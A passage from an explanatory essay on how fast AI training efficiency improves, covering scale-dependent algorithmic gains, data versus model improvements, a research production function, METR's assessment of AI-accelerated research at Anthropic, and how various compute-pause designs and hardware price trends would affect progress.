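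The revision shows how sensitive the result is to small changes in the measurements. It includes LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters, compared with 11.2 million in the first version. The Transformer's measured advantage rose slightly at both points, from 6.3× to 7.9× and from 26× to 29×, but it grew less steeply between them, which halved the total for 2023.

The choice of settings also affects the comparison. Researchers have spent years tuning Transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. In one test, switching off dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, reduced a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

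The direction of the finding is more certain than its size. Transformers clearly gained on LSTMs within the tested range, and the calculated gain at 2017's scale, 77× to 91×, is fairly close to the 60× that Ho and colleagues attribute to the switch. The figures in the thousands are much less certain.

### The same algorithms with compute held fixed

According to Forethought, the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 would have been about 155× instead of 21,400× if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The compute needed to reach a given loss would have halved about every 13 months instead of every 7.

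The 155× figure is rough. In the paper's text, Gundlach and colleagues estimate only about 20× progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is hard to reconcile with the 26× they measured in a smaller run. A line through their two measured points gives about 110× at 10¹⁸ FLOP, before counting mixture-of-experts, so 155× seems closer to their data.

In the earlier example of a cap that sits a hundredfold below a dangerous capability, efficiency gains would close the gap in 3.7 years at the growing-compute rate of 3.5× a year, or in 7.3 years at the fixed-compute rate of about 1.9× a year.

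Even the slower rate probably overstates how fast algorithms alone would raise efficiency under a cap, because most of the 155× comes from replacing the LSTM, a one-time gain. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, correcting the split between model size and training text gives almost no gain. The remaining changes in the table give about 2.6× over the whole period, or 13% a year. This figure excludes better data and all post-training, so it is not a forecast of progress during a pause.

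The choice of baseline can also create the appearance of progress. Suppose developers train the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and only increase the compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its gain over an LSTM would grow by 63% a year, but they take its gain over an ordinary Transformer to be a constant 2×. A study that used LSTMs as its baseline would therefore report rapid algorithmic progress even though nobody had invented anything.

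Byrnes therefore regards the eight-month halving time in published models as mostly an artefact of the method. That seems too strong for a developer whose compute is growing, since the savings relative to the old method are real. But under a cap on compute, this part of the trend would stop. Scale dependence so affects how well limits on training size work compared with limits on research, though the comparison also depends on assumptions about how researchers find new ideas.

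### Mixture-of-experts

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small subnetworks and uses only a few of them for each token. It can therefore have far more parameters than an ordinary dense model that uses the same compute per token. Gundlach and colleagues put the efficiency gain at 2×, a figure they took from other research. It was the largest of the gains they treated as the same at every scale, though they called the effect of scale uncertain.

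Later evidence suggests that the gain is larger. Forethought cites two scaling studies of these models, one estimating a 7× gain over dense models at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20× gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both studies the gain grows with compute, but its size is far from settled, because the study with the smaller run reports the larger gain.

Some of the disagreement may come from comparisons that train both designs on the amount of text that suits the dense one, which underestimates the gain from using experts. A commenter on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, the MIT group's summary of its work, drew on experiments that gave each design its own best amount of text. The gain was about 3× for models that used one in eight of their experts and about 6× for models that used one in 32. These models also needed three and six times as many tokens per active parameter as dense models,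 respectively.

If the gains from mixture-of-experts depend on scale, even less of the past progress would have happened with compute held fixed. Scale dependence would also seem less peculiar to the LSTM, since this comparison is between two Transformer designs.

### Better data against better models

Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training text. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter the text heavily and add text that other models wrote for training. They also spend a lot on data. Epoch AI notes that Surge AI, which sells training data made with human experts, had over $1 billion in revenue.

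The MIT experiments cannot settle this, because they all used the same text. Datasets are also hard to compare by loss, since a model's loss depends on which text it has to predict.

An experiment published in September 2026 avoided that problem by scoring models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. The researchers picked a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model, and the datasets ranged from a small collection of pages linked on Reddit to a heavily filtered crawl of the web. The researchers trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset, using 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and searched for the best model size at each level of compute.

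At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data increased efficiency 12.0×, or about 1.51× a year. Replacing the 2019 model recipe with the 2025 one increased it 3.7×, or about 1.24× a year. Changing both together increased it roughly 15× over the six years, or 1.57× a year, well below the 44× that the separate gains would give if they multiplied.

These runs were very small, and both figures might be different at the frontier. Careful data selection helps a small model a lot because it has little capacity to spare for useless text. A large model can learn from more text of every kind, and heavy filtering may leave it with too little training data. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until using all the text works best. The experiment may also undervalue model improvements, because some of them help only in large runs and its recipes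 did not include mixture-of-experts.

Measuring efficiency in FLOP also leaves out some of the value of better designs. Gundlach and colleagues found that several changes saved hardly any compute but made training much more stable. Without such changes, a developer might not be able to finish a very large training run.

The experiment compared only public datasets, most of them selected from the same web crawl. It did not test text written by hired experts or generated by other models, which leading companies use heavily, so the data advantage could be larger in practice. It could also run out sooner for developers who rely on selecting better pages from the existing web.

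Epoch AI thinks data and scale dependence both matter, but gives one reason to favour data. Capabilities kept improving in the year before its essay, although training compute grew little. Improvements that depend on larger training runs cannot easily explain that. Beren sees signs that algorithms are contributing more again, after developers mostly enlarged their models and datasets from 2022 to 2024. Examples include Muon, a possible successor to the Adam optimiser, and DeepSeek's more memory-efficient form of attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer looks back at earlier text.

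### How Byrnes adds up the gains

Byrnes, who acknowledges having no experience training language models, tries to account for the gains over the whole period since the Transformer arrived. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 total less than 10×, not counting the Transformer itself and the right settings for it. Mixture-of-experts contributes 2× to 3×. Five smaller changes that the MIT group examined add less than 1.5× together, and Byrnes allows another 2× for tricks the group left out. Combined, these gains come to about 30% a year.

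That is close to the 24% a year for model recipes in the 2026 experiment, and not far from the 13% a year that remains in the MIT figures once the two large changes are removed. All three numbers are rough, and two rely on the same experiments. Still, they suggest that improvements to the network and its training rule have been slow in ordinary pretraining since 2018, at least in small runs.

Byrnes puts several other kinds of progress in separate categories. Some innovations reduce memory use so that models can handle much longer texts, but Byrnes does not know how to convert that benefit into a compute saving. Others make better use of a particular set of chips. These can cut costs by perhaps 20× compared with a careless first attempt, but the gains are limited because a chip cannot be more than 100% busy. Better data also helps, though Byrnes leaves open how much. Reasoning and the ability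 to handle images let models do new things, so a single efficiency figure does not describe these advances well.

As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, a fall of roughly 600× in seven years. Byrnes suggests one way to divide this up:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
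|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Better use of the chips | 2.5× |
| Better data | 8× |

The factors multiply to 600, but Byrnes chose them to be plausible and did not measure them. Better algorithms and data together account for 40×, or about 1.7× a year. This is well below the 3× a year from published models, though it applies to a model that was already small by 2020 standards.

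Byrnes also suspects that some of the higher figures from companies count the same gain twice. Suppose a developer expands its cluster, and its chips are then busy only 40% of the time instead of 60%. Engineers later bring this back to 60%, which the company might record as a 1.5× algorithmic improvement. But if the growth in hardware is calculated as though all the new chips were busy 60% of the time, it already includes that gain. Byrnes thinks this could explain part of Dario Amodei's guess of 4× a year. Byrnes takes that guess to imply a gain of at least roughly 3,000× over seven years, even if progress was somewhat slower at first.

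### How companies probably measure their own progress

If companies measured their progress against LSTMs, scale dependence would inflate their figures enormously. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks they use a much more recent baseline. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he asks whether AI systems that do AI research could improve themselves rapidly without more chips. A pause that caps training runs raises a similar question, because training compute would also stay about the same while research continued.

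Davidson illustrates the argument with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the company reports an efficiency gain of about 3.3×. Part of that gain may exist only because the new model is larger. The company can remove this part by training a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this smaller model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5×.

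The difference is modest because compute only tripled between the two models. Both have the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, so that advantage cancels out and only innovations from the past year can inflate the result. Even if those innovations depended on scale as much as the Transformer did, tripling the compute would make the gain look about 1.5 times too large. The corresponding factor for 2017 to 2025, measured against an LSTM, is 138 (21,400 divided by 155).

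Davidson concludes that companies probably re-measure their algorithms every few months, near their current scale, so scale dependence inflates their figures only slightly. If so, most of the 10× yearly progress that people in the industry talk about could continue with compute held fixed. That is much higher than the rate estimated from the small experiments, although company figures may include gains from data and post-training, which the experiments leave out.

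The argument depends on a guess about how companies measure progress. The companies have not published the figures that would test this guess, and Davidson asks them to. The corrected calculation also holds compute fixed only for the final comparison. Researchers may have needed larger experiments to find the 2026 algorithms, and the calculation does not show what they would have found without those experiments.

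Past rates of progress at small scale may also be a poor guide to progress near the frontier. Forethought suggests that larger runs may bring new groups of useful algorithms within reach, including some that would look worthless in a small test. Researchers working under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would then have far more to explore than researchers limited to 10¹⁸ FLOP, and might progress faster than the fixed-compute estimate implies.

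### What is unknown about reinforcement learning

All these experiments concern pretraining, but many of the largest recent gains have come from reinforcement learning, especially on problems whose answers a computer can check. Nobody has published a curve showing how the compute-equivalent gain from this training changes with scale.

There are reasons to expect the gains from reinforcement learning to grow with model scale. A model that never gets an answer right earns no rewards to learn from. Beren argues that reinforcement learning began to work partly because pretrained models had become good enough to succeed some of the time. Forethought adds that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones, and considers it likely but unproven that the gains depend on scale.

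A clean experiment on reinforcement learning would be difficult because it comes after several other stages of training, and the result depends on choices made in each. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure improvement on tasks unlike the ones models practised, which may be the main benefit of reinforcement learning. A test on the practised tasks alone could miss most of the gain.

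## What sets the pace of algorithmic research, and what a pause would leave running

Efficiency gains depend on researchers with ideas, chips to test them on and, increasingly, AI systems that write the code. The yearly rates of improvement estimated from published models come from a period when companies were adding to all three. A pause would remove some of these inputs and leave others, so projecting progress during a pause requires some idea of how much each one matters.

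### A production function for research

Economists use a production function to relate the output of a process to what goes into it. A simple one for algorithmic research is:

R = X^0.4 × (m × H)^0.6

R is research effort, the amount of effective research a company does in a year. X is the company's experiment compute, H is its number of researchers, and m is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies each researcher's output. All four equal 1 at the start, so the formula gives changes relative to that point.

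Research effort (R) determines how fast efficiency grows. In the simplest model, the logarithm of efficiency grows at a rate proportional to R. If a company gains 3× a year when R is 1, it gains 9× a year when R is 2 and about 1.7× when R is one half. In a fuller model, each gain would be harder to find than the last, so all of these rates would fall over time.

The exponent of 0.4 comes from the AI Futures Project, which assumes that 10× more experiment compute gives about 2.5× more research effort (10^0.4 ≈ 2.5). No leading developer is known to have changed its experiment compute tenfold while keeping its staff and tools the same, so this figure is a judgment rather than a measurement. The formula also applies the same exponent at every scale, although a second tenfold cut might reduce research effort by a much larger factor than the first. The exponent of 0.6 for labour rests on the further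 assumption that doubling every input doubles research effort, which is probably generous because larger teams duplicate more work.

Suppose a pause cuts experiment compute tenfold and changes nothing else. Research effort falls to 40% of its old level, and a yearly efficiency gain of 3× becomes about 1.55×. The hundredfold gap from the earlier example would then take about 10.5 years to close, up from 4.2 years at the old pace.

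### Whether labour can replace compute

The formula above is a Cobb–Douglas function, in which enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of another. To offset the tenfold cut in compute, researchers would have to get 4.6 times as much done. That would be hard to achieve by hiring, but perhaps not with AI assistance.

Many people doubt that labour can stand in for compute so easily. A researcher with ten times as many ideas still needs chips to find out which of them work. Another formula, with what economists call a constant elasticity of substitution, allows for this:

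R = [0.4 × X^ρ + 0.6 × (m × H)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas. When ρ is negative, the scarcer input limits research effort. With ρ = −1, for example, if compute stays fixed, research effort can never exceed 2.5 times its starting level, however much labour is added.

The two versions nearly agree about small changes and differ enormously about large ones:

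| Change in inputs | Research effort, Cobb–Douglas | Research effort, ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10× labour | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 100× labour | 15.8 | 2.5 |
| One tenth of the compute | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| One tenth of the compute, 10× labour | 1.6 | 0.25 |

The bottom row describes a pause that restricts experiment compute while AI assistance keeps improving. If labour substitutes easily for compute, research ends up faster than before the pause. If it does not, the extra labour hardly helps, and research runs at a quarter of its old speed.

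### What past discoveries took

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) examined how much compute researchers had needed to make their discoveries. Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in the earlier models these built on. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were leading open models when they came out, and their developers described the training in detail.

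For each innovation, Barnett estimated the training compute of every model in the paper that introduced it and added up the results. The original Transformer paper comes to 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, including variants its researchers trained only for comparison. They used one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. Byte-pair encoding, a common way of cutting text into tokens, took 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention, took 6.2 × 10²⁰.

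Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP to develop. Most of these do the same mathematics faster, so researchers didn't have to train a model to know that the answer would be the same. Developing these innovations may still have required many chips at once. The work on ZeRO, a technique for spreading training across chips, used hardware with the combined speed of about 50 Nvidia H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a compute cap. About half would have been, whether each was limited to the compute used to train GPT-2 or to eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

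A cap of eight H100s is looser than it sounds, because at 40% of full speed they would perform roughly 8 × 10²¹ FLOP in a month, 200 times the total for the Transformer paper. Researchers short of chips could also run experiments for longer, stop unpromising ones sooner or choose smaller models. For these reasons, Barnett thinks the count overstates how much a cap would have blocked.

But the catalogue also omits a lot of compute. It contains only successes, and papers rarely report the failed experiments that came before them. It also excludes the earlier work on which each innovation built. It covers only pretraining and open models, so it leaves out the compute that companies used to make discoveries they kept secret or to develop reinforcement learning methods.

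Half of the innovations also doesn't mean half of the progress, because a count gives major advances the same weight as a small change to how a network keeps its numbers in range. Of two major advances, the Transformer would have passed the GPT-2 test easily, but the Chinchilla correction to the balance between model size and training text would have failed it, because that work involved training over 400 models, some far larger than GPT-2.

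Discoveries that need little compute may also be getting rarer. Among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the FLOP used per innovation grew 2.53× a year (95% interval 1.86× to 3.38×), and the capacity of the hardware used grew 2.14× a year. Computation per dollar improved only about 1.3× a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trends continued to 2028, a typical innovation would use 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks a cap around those levels might slow research, even though they are 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

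This growth does not prove that discoveries need more compute than they used to. Barnett's data show that teams with more hardware ran larger experiments, and some of those teams could probably have made the same discoveries with less compute.

### Finding an idea and proving that it scales

Barnett's totals mostly cover the first paper about an idea. Someone then has to show that the idea still helps in a much larger model, which often takes far more compute than the original discovery. Without that evidence, a developer who adopts the idea risks an expensive training run based only on a small experiment.

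The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) as quickly as possible on eight H100s, the same hardware as in Barnett's stricter scenario. METR's *Notes* (2026), a list of short research updates from an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes a study of who contributed what. The third record introduced Muon, the possible successor to the Adam optimiser, and contestants were still finding major changes to the network at the 58th. Eight chips were therefore enough for important discoveries, but a record on a model this small can't show that a trick will also help one thousands of times larger.

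The company Magic concentrated on efficiency because it had few chips. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports a base model, meaning one that has only been pretrained, that matches the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the FLOP. Magic used around half of GPT-3's pretraining compute, which would be about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and spent roughly $0.5 million. It then scaled up tenfold for about $4 million, and the resulting model did better on tests of text prediction than every public open base model.

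A training-compute cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have allowed all of Magic's work, including the larger run that confirmed the method still worked. Researchers under such a cap couldn't confirm that an idea works above it, but they wouldn't need to, because they wouldn't be training models that large. Under a cap at GPT-2's level, researchers could still find ideas, but they would have little evidence about how those ideas behave in larger models. The level of the cap therefore matters more than one would infer from Barnett's count of discoveries.

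### The break in OpenAI's loss record

Leading companies keep mostly secret how the inputs combine, but OpenAI has published one part of the output, a record of loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to this record for METR, leaving out an unreleased OpenAI model. In their fit, loss falls by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, a sevenfold acceleration. The size of the acceleration depends on how one draws the lines, and METR's range is four to ten times, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

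Steady growth in compute and efficiency could not cause such a break. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, then under the power law loss falls by a constant percentage each year, so the absolute fall should shrink slightly as loss gets lower. For loss to fall seven times as fast from about the same level, the logarithm of effective compute has to grow seven times as fast. A company whose effective pretraining compute had been growing 1.5× a year would need growth of about 17× a year.

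Part of the explanation is that the earlier slope was very flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Only the much larger GPT-4.5 stood out in that period. Most of OpenAI's progress came from post-training and the switch to reasoning models, which work through a problem in many tokens before answering. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

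The flat stretch may also be partly due to how OpenAI measured loss. The company changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens cover more text on average, each one is harder to predict, and loss per token can rise even when a model predicts the text as a whole better. Without a correction, the change would hide some of the progress made before 2026 and exaggerate the later break. The test sample is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

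The chart doesn't show training compute either. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same plot with FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI found better methods or trained much larger models.

### Better research or a backlog

The break may be connected to AI assistance, which OpenAI's researchers have been using more and more. If AI tools are speeding up pretraining research, loss should fall faster, and the trend could continue or steepen. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects AI to help bring a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

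In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous gw (2026) offers another explanation, which requires no change in the speed of research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its supply of chips kept growing. Around March 2026 it finished a model codenamed Spud, which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three or four months, so OpenAI had time to scale up again.

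On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and began to use chips it already had. gw does not claim to be certain of this, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

The timing fits gw's account well. OpenAI must have settled most of the methods behind a model released around March 2026 before training began, when AI assistants were much weaker than they are now. A backlog can also produce a sudden break more easily than a gradual rise in research speed.

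Anthropic's loss curve gives some further support. Kaplan published it on December 4, 2026, in response to Pachocki. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), it runs from the first Claude model to Anthropic's latest internal ones. The two companies measured loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less distinct than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR suggests this may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's stayed fairly flat.

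On gw's account, a company that kept improving its pretraining would have had less of a backlog to release. But Anthropic seems to have sped up too, and a backlog at OpenAI cannot explain that. OpenAI's sevenfold break most likely combines a one-time release of its backlog with a smaller rise in the underlying pace.

If so, 0.156 a year is a poor forecast of what research could achieve during a pause. The episode also resembles a small-scale pause, because OpenAI's largest pretraining runs stalled while research continued, and the accumulated gains then arrived within a few months.

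### Why capability indices show no matching break

Benchmark scores and OpenAI's loss began improving faster at different times. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one scale, began rising 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's loss was barely changing in that period. When the loss began to fall faster, in February 2026, neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index showed a change in trend.

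Reinforcement learning explains much of the earlier mismatch. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, an early reasoning model, had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica notes that GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight possible growth curves on four capability measures. On three of them, the best fit was one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

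These three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reward a model for getting them right. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It uses a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of data on this measure from before reasoning models, so it might have missed an acceleration.

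In December 2026, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggested why there was no break in 2026. They think models differ in how well they predict a single token, which loss measures, and in how well they use many tokens to work towards an answer. Models can use tokens flexibly on the capability indices, so their scores depend on both abilities. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in their use of tokens up to 2025 and mainly in prediction after that. If so, the combined index could have risen steadily even though the main source of improvement changed.

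The explanation is plausible, but it requires gains from longer reasoning to have slowed at about the time gains from pretraining picked up. Techkoll notes that METR published it as a rough research note, with less review than its main reports. Alternatively, better pretraining may take time to show up in benchmarks because developers first have to adapt their post-training to the new base models.

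### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

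METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others, or that its earlier models' scores may have been too low.

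METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up of late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because, as the report discloses, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential details from helping its rivals move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and lists the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It also acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not persuade everyone.

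METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. It also found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

The pace of progress has changed at different times on different measures:

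| Measure | Change in pace | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, best model from any developer | April 2024 | 1.9× |
| METR's time horizon, the length of task that models can complete half the time | October 2024 | 1.4× |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | October 2025 | 1.9× |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | About 7× |

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page begun in 2024) uses the dates to argue against AI assistance as the cause. The 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025. On this account, each company had a single speed-up of about twofold. Nobody credited coding assistants with OpenAI's speed-up, because they were not good enough in 2024. The simplest explanation for Anthropic's speed-up would be that the company began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year or more after OpenAI.

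This argument deserves a lot of weight because it explains two events with one cause and uses only public data. It also fits the lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers together. METR's evidence for its own explanation comes largely from interviews and internal records that outsiders cannot see, and even METR says non-AI factors played a role in late 2025.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's AECI chart in several ways. The data fit well with a one-time jump at Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, followed by progress at 1.6 to 1.7 times the old pace. dprkay suspects that the acceleration was closer to 1.5× for much of 2026 and reached 2× only recently. Hiring may have contributed as well. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mention it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest.

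### How much AI assistance adds

The production function gives a rough check on whether AI assistance could have had so large an effect. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. According to *Notes*, Thomas Kwa of METR argues that under standard economic assumptions this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. For example, if coding used to take half of a researcher's effort, a Cobb–Douglas formula gives a productivity multiplier, m, of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. With that value and no extra compute or hiring, research effort rises about 1.9-fold.

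METR's similar figure is for the growth of capability, which also depends on training compute. If training compute kept growing at its old pace, algorithmic research must have sped up by more than the index did. Suppose compute had been growing 4× a year and efficiency 3×. For capability to rise 1.9 times as fast, efficiency gains would have to come about three times as fast as before. AI coding assistance would then explain only part of the acceleration, and hiring, more experiment compute and new training methods could explain the rest. Kwa's estimate could be too low, since it ignores help with anything other than code, or too high, if AI writes longer code than people do.

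Data from OpenAI suggest that the extra labour might not lead to proportionally more experiments. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) cites company figures showing that researchers' use of AI tokens has risen about 900% since July. Lines of code per contributor have also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion, because OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's and should help OpenAI's researchers about as much.

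A shortage of chips would produce this pattern, because researchers could plan and code far more experiments than before but could not run them all. The number of experiments is an imperfect measure, because AI assistance may also help researchers choose better experiments or learn more from each one.

Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the Anthropic findings rule out the most pessimistic views about substituting labour for compute. If extra labour has already doubled the speed of research, the limit on the speed-up from labour must be above 2. In the formula above, ρ = −2 gives a limit of about 1.6, so a true doubling would rule that value out. With ρ = −1 the limit is 2.5, so the bottleneck could still lie slightly beyond a doubling. Davidson thinks a later bottleneck of this kind is the most plausible and remains possible. METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming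 year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

Anthropic's compute was growing throughout the period METR studied, so the findings show, at most, that AI assistance can speed up research at a company that keeps adding chips. They don't show what effect it would have at a company whose chip supply has stopped growing or has shrunk, as might happen under a pause.

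### What each kind of pause would cut

A cap on training compute doesn't directly take away any of the three inputs. It may increase one of them, experiment compute, by freeing chips that companies would have used for their largest training runs. If half of a developer's research chips had gone to such runs, moving them all to experiments would double experiment compute and raise research effort by about a third. Researchers would still have help from existing AI models, which developers could keep improving as long as each training run stayed under the cap.

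Limits on other targets leave different inputs running:

| Pause design | Human researchers | Experiment compute | AI assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-compute cap | Continue | Continues and may grow | Continues; new models improve within the cap |
| Limit on the total supply of chips | Continue | Stops growing or falls | Continues, but competes with experiments for chips |
| Limit on experiment compute | Continue | Falls | Continues, unless the limit also covers AI use by researchers |
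| Ban on algorithmic research | Move to other work, if they comply | Falls | Remains available to anyone who breaks the ban |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Continue | Continues | Continues and can improve through post-training |

If chips were limited, a company would have to choose between running more experiments and giving its researchers more AI labour, because both use the same chips. The cost of that labour is no longer trivial. By dprkay's reading of an OpenAI chart, a researcher at the 90th percentile was using $7,500 of AI a day by mid-August 2026, twice as much as five weeks earlier. At list prices, that would be about $2.7 million a year for one person, although running the models costs OpenAI much less.

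The gains from AI assistance would be the most likely to continue under a cap on training runs. If assistance doubles the speed of research and the cap does not affect it, an efficiency gain of 3× a year becomes 9×, and the hundredfold gap closes in 2.1 years instead of 4.2. If most of the recent speed-up came from a backlog at OpenAI and Anthropic's late start on reasoning training, progress under the cap would be closer to the older pace once those gains ran out. Restricting experiment compute would slow research in either case, but how much depends on ρ, which published data do not yet determine.

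## How fast hardware gets cheaper

Computation gets cheaper even without better algorithms, because chipmakers keep releasing better chips. Developers train most AI systems on graphics processing units (GPUs), originally made for drawing images, or on chips that companies such as Google designed for AI. Newer chips cost more but do more computation per dollar. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) compares two of Nvidia's leading chips, the P100, which cost $5,700 in 2016, and the H100, which cost $34,000 in 2022. The H100 cost six times as much but does 17 times as much computation per dollar.

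### Measuring performance per dollar

The basic measure is a single division:

price-performance = peak FLOP per second / price

Peak performance is the top speed on the maker's specification sheet. The price is harder to determine because big buyers negotiate privately. In one dataset, Epoch AI lists the H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, but in another it lists the chip at $25,000 throughout. The difference between $25,000 and the 2022 price of $34,000 equals about a year of normal progress. A chip also needs a server, so for an earlier trend Epoch AI divided the price of a complete eight-GPU server by eight.

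Inflation makes less difference. Epoch AI's newest growth rate is 49% a year in constant dollars and 45% in ordinary ones.

The number format matters more. Chips can calculate with numbers of 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and those with fewer bits are less precise but quicker to process. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles a chip's speed. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit numbers, precise to about seven decimal places, for every chip. This keeps the comparison consistent over time but misses gains in the less precise formats that developers now use for AI. Epoch AI's newest series instead multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each, so doing twice as many operations with half the bits leaves the result unchanged.

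None of these measures includes utilisation, the share of peak speed that a developer achieves in practice. Suppose an H100 costs $30,000, has a peak of 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second and runs at 40% of that for four years. It performs about 5 × 10²² FLOP, or 1.7 × 10¹⁸ per dollar, so a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses about $6 million worth of chips. Servers, electricity and staff cost extra. If engineers raised utilisation to 60%, the chip cost would fall to $4 million with no change in the hardware.

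### The trend since 2022

In 2022, Epoch AI studied 470 GPUs and found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, or 1.33× a year. Among GPUs that researchers used for machine learning, it doubled in just over two years, or 1.4× a year. Some earlier work had found a doubling time of more than four years. In 2025, most people were still using a figure of about 1.3× a year.

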